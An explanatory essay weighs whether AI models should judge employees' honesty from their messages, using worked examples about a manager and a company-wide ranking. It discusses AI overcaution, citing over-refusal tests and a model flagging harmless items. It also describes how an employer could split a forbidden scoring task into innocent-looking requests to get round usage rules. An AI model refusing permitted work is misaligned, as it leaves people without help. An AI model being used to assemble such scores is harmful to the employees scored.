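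Researchers could test how models respond to the same messages with different requests, such as "score her honesty", "summarise what she agreed to" and "check this date against the log". They could also vary who claims to be asking, since a manager, an HR investigator and an employee who feels bullied might all paste in the same emails.

The researchers would need to count both harmful answers and needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Klyman describes similar tests in which Anthropic measured how often Claude 3 refused harmless requests because it misclassified them as violations.

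### The case for refusing

The best reason to refuse is that no valid measure of character from ordinary messages exists. In the largest test of lie detection, prompted models were right only about 55% of the time, and nobody has shown that they can recognise an uncooperative colleague. A character score of 62 out of 100 looks like a measurement, and a manager cannot tell that almost no evidence supports it.

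In 2022 Microsoft decided to stop selling facial analysis that guessed people's emotions, gender or age (Mui, 2022, *A.I. that guesses your emotions could be misused*). Microsoft's Natasha Crampton cited "the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of 'emotions'", privacy concerns and the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups of people (Biometric Update, *Microsoft restricts facial recognition services, sunsets facial analysis*). The term "uncooperative" is no better defined than an emotion. Lying is easier to define, but the wording of a message seldom reveals it.

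Models are improving quickly, but a provider can lift a restriction on judging employees' character when someone produces a good test on real work messages. If it allowed these judgments before then, it would be using employees to find out whether the product works.

Another problem is that the employee can't respond, because the manager chooses which messages the model will judge and the employee doesn't know it is happening. Suppose an employee sent 600 messages last year and 12 of them were curt. If the manager pastes in only those 12, the employee will seem curt all the time. An HR officer could also hear only the manager's side at first, but can then speak to the employee, which a chatbot usually can't do.

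An employee can also be misjudged in the same way at one job after another. Suppose each of five employers has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that an honest person is evasive. If they judge independently, the chance that all five get it wrong is 1 in 100,000. If they all use a model that misjudges 10% of honest people because of how they write, the same 10% will be misjudged at every company. The average number of wrong verdicts is the same, but in the second case people can't escape a wrong verdict by changing jobs. Real employers use different prompts and models, so the overlap would be smaller. A shared model also has an advantage, since fixing its bias once would help employees at every company that uses it.

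Finally, a model makes retaliation easier. A manager who learns that an employee has complained about him could paste in her messages, ask for signs of dishonesty, and get a calm, well-organised memo in a minute. Without the model, he might have spent an evening building that case, and the result would have sounded resentful.

He can also keep rewording the question until he gets the answer he wants. If each wording has a 20% chance of leading the model to call her dishonest, and the results are independent, ten wordings give him an 89% chance of getting that verdict at least once. He can then show HR that answer and delete the rest. In Barkett and colleagues' experiment, a small change to the prompt was enough to more than halve the share of reviews that Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged true.

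### The case against refusing

A blanket refusal would also hurt people the rule should protect. Suppose an employee has 200 messages from her manager and thinks they amount to harassment. She may want help putting them in order, finding the ones sent after she asked him to stop, and comparing them with the company's policy. A model that refuses to say anything negative about a named colleague is no use to her. Her employer can still pay a lawyer to do the same work, so the refusal adds to the employer's existing advantage.

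An investigator looking into a fraud similarly has to decide which of thousands of emails to read first, and a model can help with that without deciding who is guilty. Klyman warns that strict enforcement of usage policies can limit beneficial uses, and blocking this use would be a clear example.

Refusing also doesn't stop the manager from reaching a conclusion. A manager who judges the messages alone won't be any more accurate, since people are about as bad as prompted models at detecting lies. Some managers would try another model, which might be worse. In Hu's tests, a freely available Llama model flagged most of the harmless items.

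The number of accusations matters as well as their accuracy, which weakens this argument. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people made far more accusations when they could buy a classifier's verdict. If they behaved the same way when only 2% of statements were lies, rather than half as in the experiment, taking the classifier away would prevent about 88 wrongful accusations and about 3 correct ones per 1,000 statements.

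That calculation extrapolates a long way from an experiment about strangers' weekend plans, and people might accuse less often if they knew that lies were rare. Still, the calculation suggests that a manager who can't get a verdict may drop the matter, which would usually be the right outcome.

A harder objection is that the model can't verify who is asking. A manager planning to retaliate can claim to be an HR investigator, and a harasser can claim to be the victim. The rule protects nobody if the model accepts every such claim, but requiring proof would turn away most honest people, who can't prove who they are in a chat window.

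*Claude's Constitution* suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a particular request and choosing the response that would be best for the whole group. Of 1,000 people who ask for a timeline of a colleague's messages, most probably have a decent reason, and a malicious user gains little because they could make the timeline themselves. A score for the colleague's honesty would be unreliable no matter why someone asked for it. The model can therefore provide the timeline and decline to give the score without knowing who sent either request.

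A model that won't discuss people at all is also somewhat patronising. Employees often ask a friend whether a message from the boss sounds annoyed, and it seems harmless to ask a chatbot the same thing. Judging an employee for the boss is riskier because the boss has more power. If the model wrongly tells the boss that an employee sounds dishonest, the employee may lose their job, whereas wrongly telling an employee that the boss sounds annoyed may give them an anxious weekend.

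### Describing the messages instead

A model could avoid both extremes by describing the messages and declining to judge the person who wrote them. It can quote the words that matter and mention innocent explanations that fit them. If a message contains a factual claim, the model can compare the claim with the records or suggest which ones to check. It would not give a score, diagnose a motive or say whether the writer is honest.

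When someone asks whether a colleague is lying and the messages don't show it either way, a language model that says it can't tell from the messages is giving the correct answer, not really dodging the question.

Describing a message can include a firm judgment about what it contains. "If you report this, I'll make sure you never work here again" is a threat, and a model should call it one even if the writer may have been having a bad day. The case for restraint applies to what the words don't reveal.

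This approach can still produce descriptions that are accurate but unfair. "She did not answer until the manager had asked three times" may be true, but it leaves out that she was on a plane. The model can't correct the omission if the manager doesn't know about the flight or doesn't mention it.

If a model ends every answer with the same innocent explanations, such as that the writer might be busy, tired or unfamiliar with English, managers will learn to skip them. An explanation is more useful if it is specific enough to check. For example, the model could point out that someone's short replies all date from a week when the calendar shows they were covering two jobs.

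A determined employer can also rebuild the score from answers to innocent-looking questions. It could ask the model whether each of an employee's messages answers the question it replies to, count the noes in a spreadsheet and label the total "candour". The employee would then have a candour score even though the model had never judged anyone's character.

Nobody seems to have tested whether managers make fewer wrong accusations when a model describes messages than when it gives a verdict. In research on AI explanations, people deferred less to the AI when an explanation made its answer easy to check, which is some reason for optimism. A quotation and a date are easy to check, but that research didn't involve managers with a grievance.

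### A manager asks about twelve messages

Suppose a late delivery has annoyed a manager. He pastes in twelve messages from Leila, who handles orders, and asks whether she is dishonest and difficult to work with. In one, she writes:

> The supplier has confirmed the 14th.

The goods arrived on the 21st. In two other messages, Leila turns down extra work because she is covering for a colleague on leave. In two more, she just points him to an email she sent on Monday, and the remaining seven are routine.

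If the model refuses outright, it does Leila no harm, but the manager still doesn't know why the delivery was late. He may ask another chatbot, or decide on his own that she lied.

If the model complies, it might report a pattern of deflection and give Leila 4 out of 10 for honesty. It could quote many messages in support, because turning down work and referring someone to an earlier email can both look like deflection. The manager might well find the assessment convincing, since it matches his view and he chose the evidence. Leila would not know the score existed, so the request would break Anthropic's rule on either reading of "without notification or their consent". OpenAI's ban on evaluating people by their social behaviour or traits appears to cover it too.

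A model that described the messages would tell the manager that he can check the claim about the 14th. If the supplier's email confirms that date, Leila told the truth and the supplier was late. If there is no such email, the supplier may have confirmed by phone, and the manager should ask her. The model would also point out that she gave a reason each time she declined work. It would add that it needs to see Monday's email to tell whether she answered the other two questions. It could ask for the manager's own messages, since she may have been replying to something rude.

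This is clearly the best of the three responses. It helps with the delivery, which is the manager's actual problem, and gives him very little to use against Leila if she has done nothing wrong. He may be dissatisfied that the model won't take his side, but a good HR officer wouldn't either at this stage.

The response could still end up in a disciplinary file. If the manager bases a formal warning on it, Anthropic's rules would probably require that a qualified person review the recommendation and that the company tell Leila it used AI. He could claim the model had supplied only internal analysis, so Leila would be safer if the company's own policy required disclosure even then.

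### A system ranks 5,000 employees

Suppose a company wants to rank its 5,000 employees by honesty, using a year of their messages, and investigate the bottom 250.

Suppose 100 of them are dishonest, and their scores average one standard deviation below everyone else's. Such a model would be about 69% accurate on an even mix of honest and dishonest people, far better than prompted models have been at judging statements. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, the bottom 250 would include about 25 dishonest people and 225 honest ones. The other 75 dishonest people would pass, and some might cite their good scores if anyone questioned them later.

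Some employees will also rank at the bottom even if no one has done anything wrong. If all 5,000 employees were honest, the company would still investigate 250 of them.

Describing the messages solved this problem for Leila, but that depends on someone reading the description, following up on the records and talking to the employee, and nobody will do that for 5,000 people. The company's software would keep whatever could go in a spreadsheet and discard the rest, including the innocent explanations. A model should therefore refuse to produce the ranking, and a coding assistant should refuse to build it.

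A model that refuses to judge character could still compare expense claims with receipts, or look for threats and slurs under a published rule. An investigator would then start with a mismatched receipt or an abusive message, and have something definite to ask the employee about. If the company is worried about morale, it could ask the model for results by department without identifying anyone.

Not all usage policies clearly forbid the ranking. OpenAI's policy appears to forbid it. Microsoft's code would forbid it if the investigations counted as unfavourable treatment, which they probably would. Google's and Anthropic's rules on monitoring depend on consent. If every employee had signed a consent form, the company could argue that Anthropic allows the ranking, provided that a qualified person reviewed any recommendation about an employee and the company told the employee about the AI.

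The requests a model receives may also contain no sign that its answers will be used to rank employees. A system could send it one message at a time with the instruction "Rate how candid this is from 1 to 10" and average the answers in separate software. Any one of those requests could have come from someone checking their own draft. Only the company and its software vendor would know what the ratings were for, though the model's provider might become suspicious if one account sent millions of these requests.
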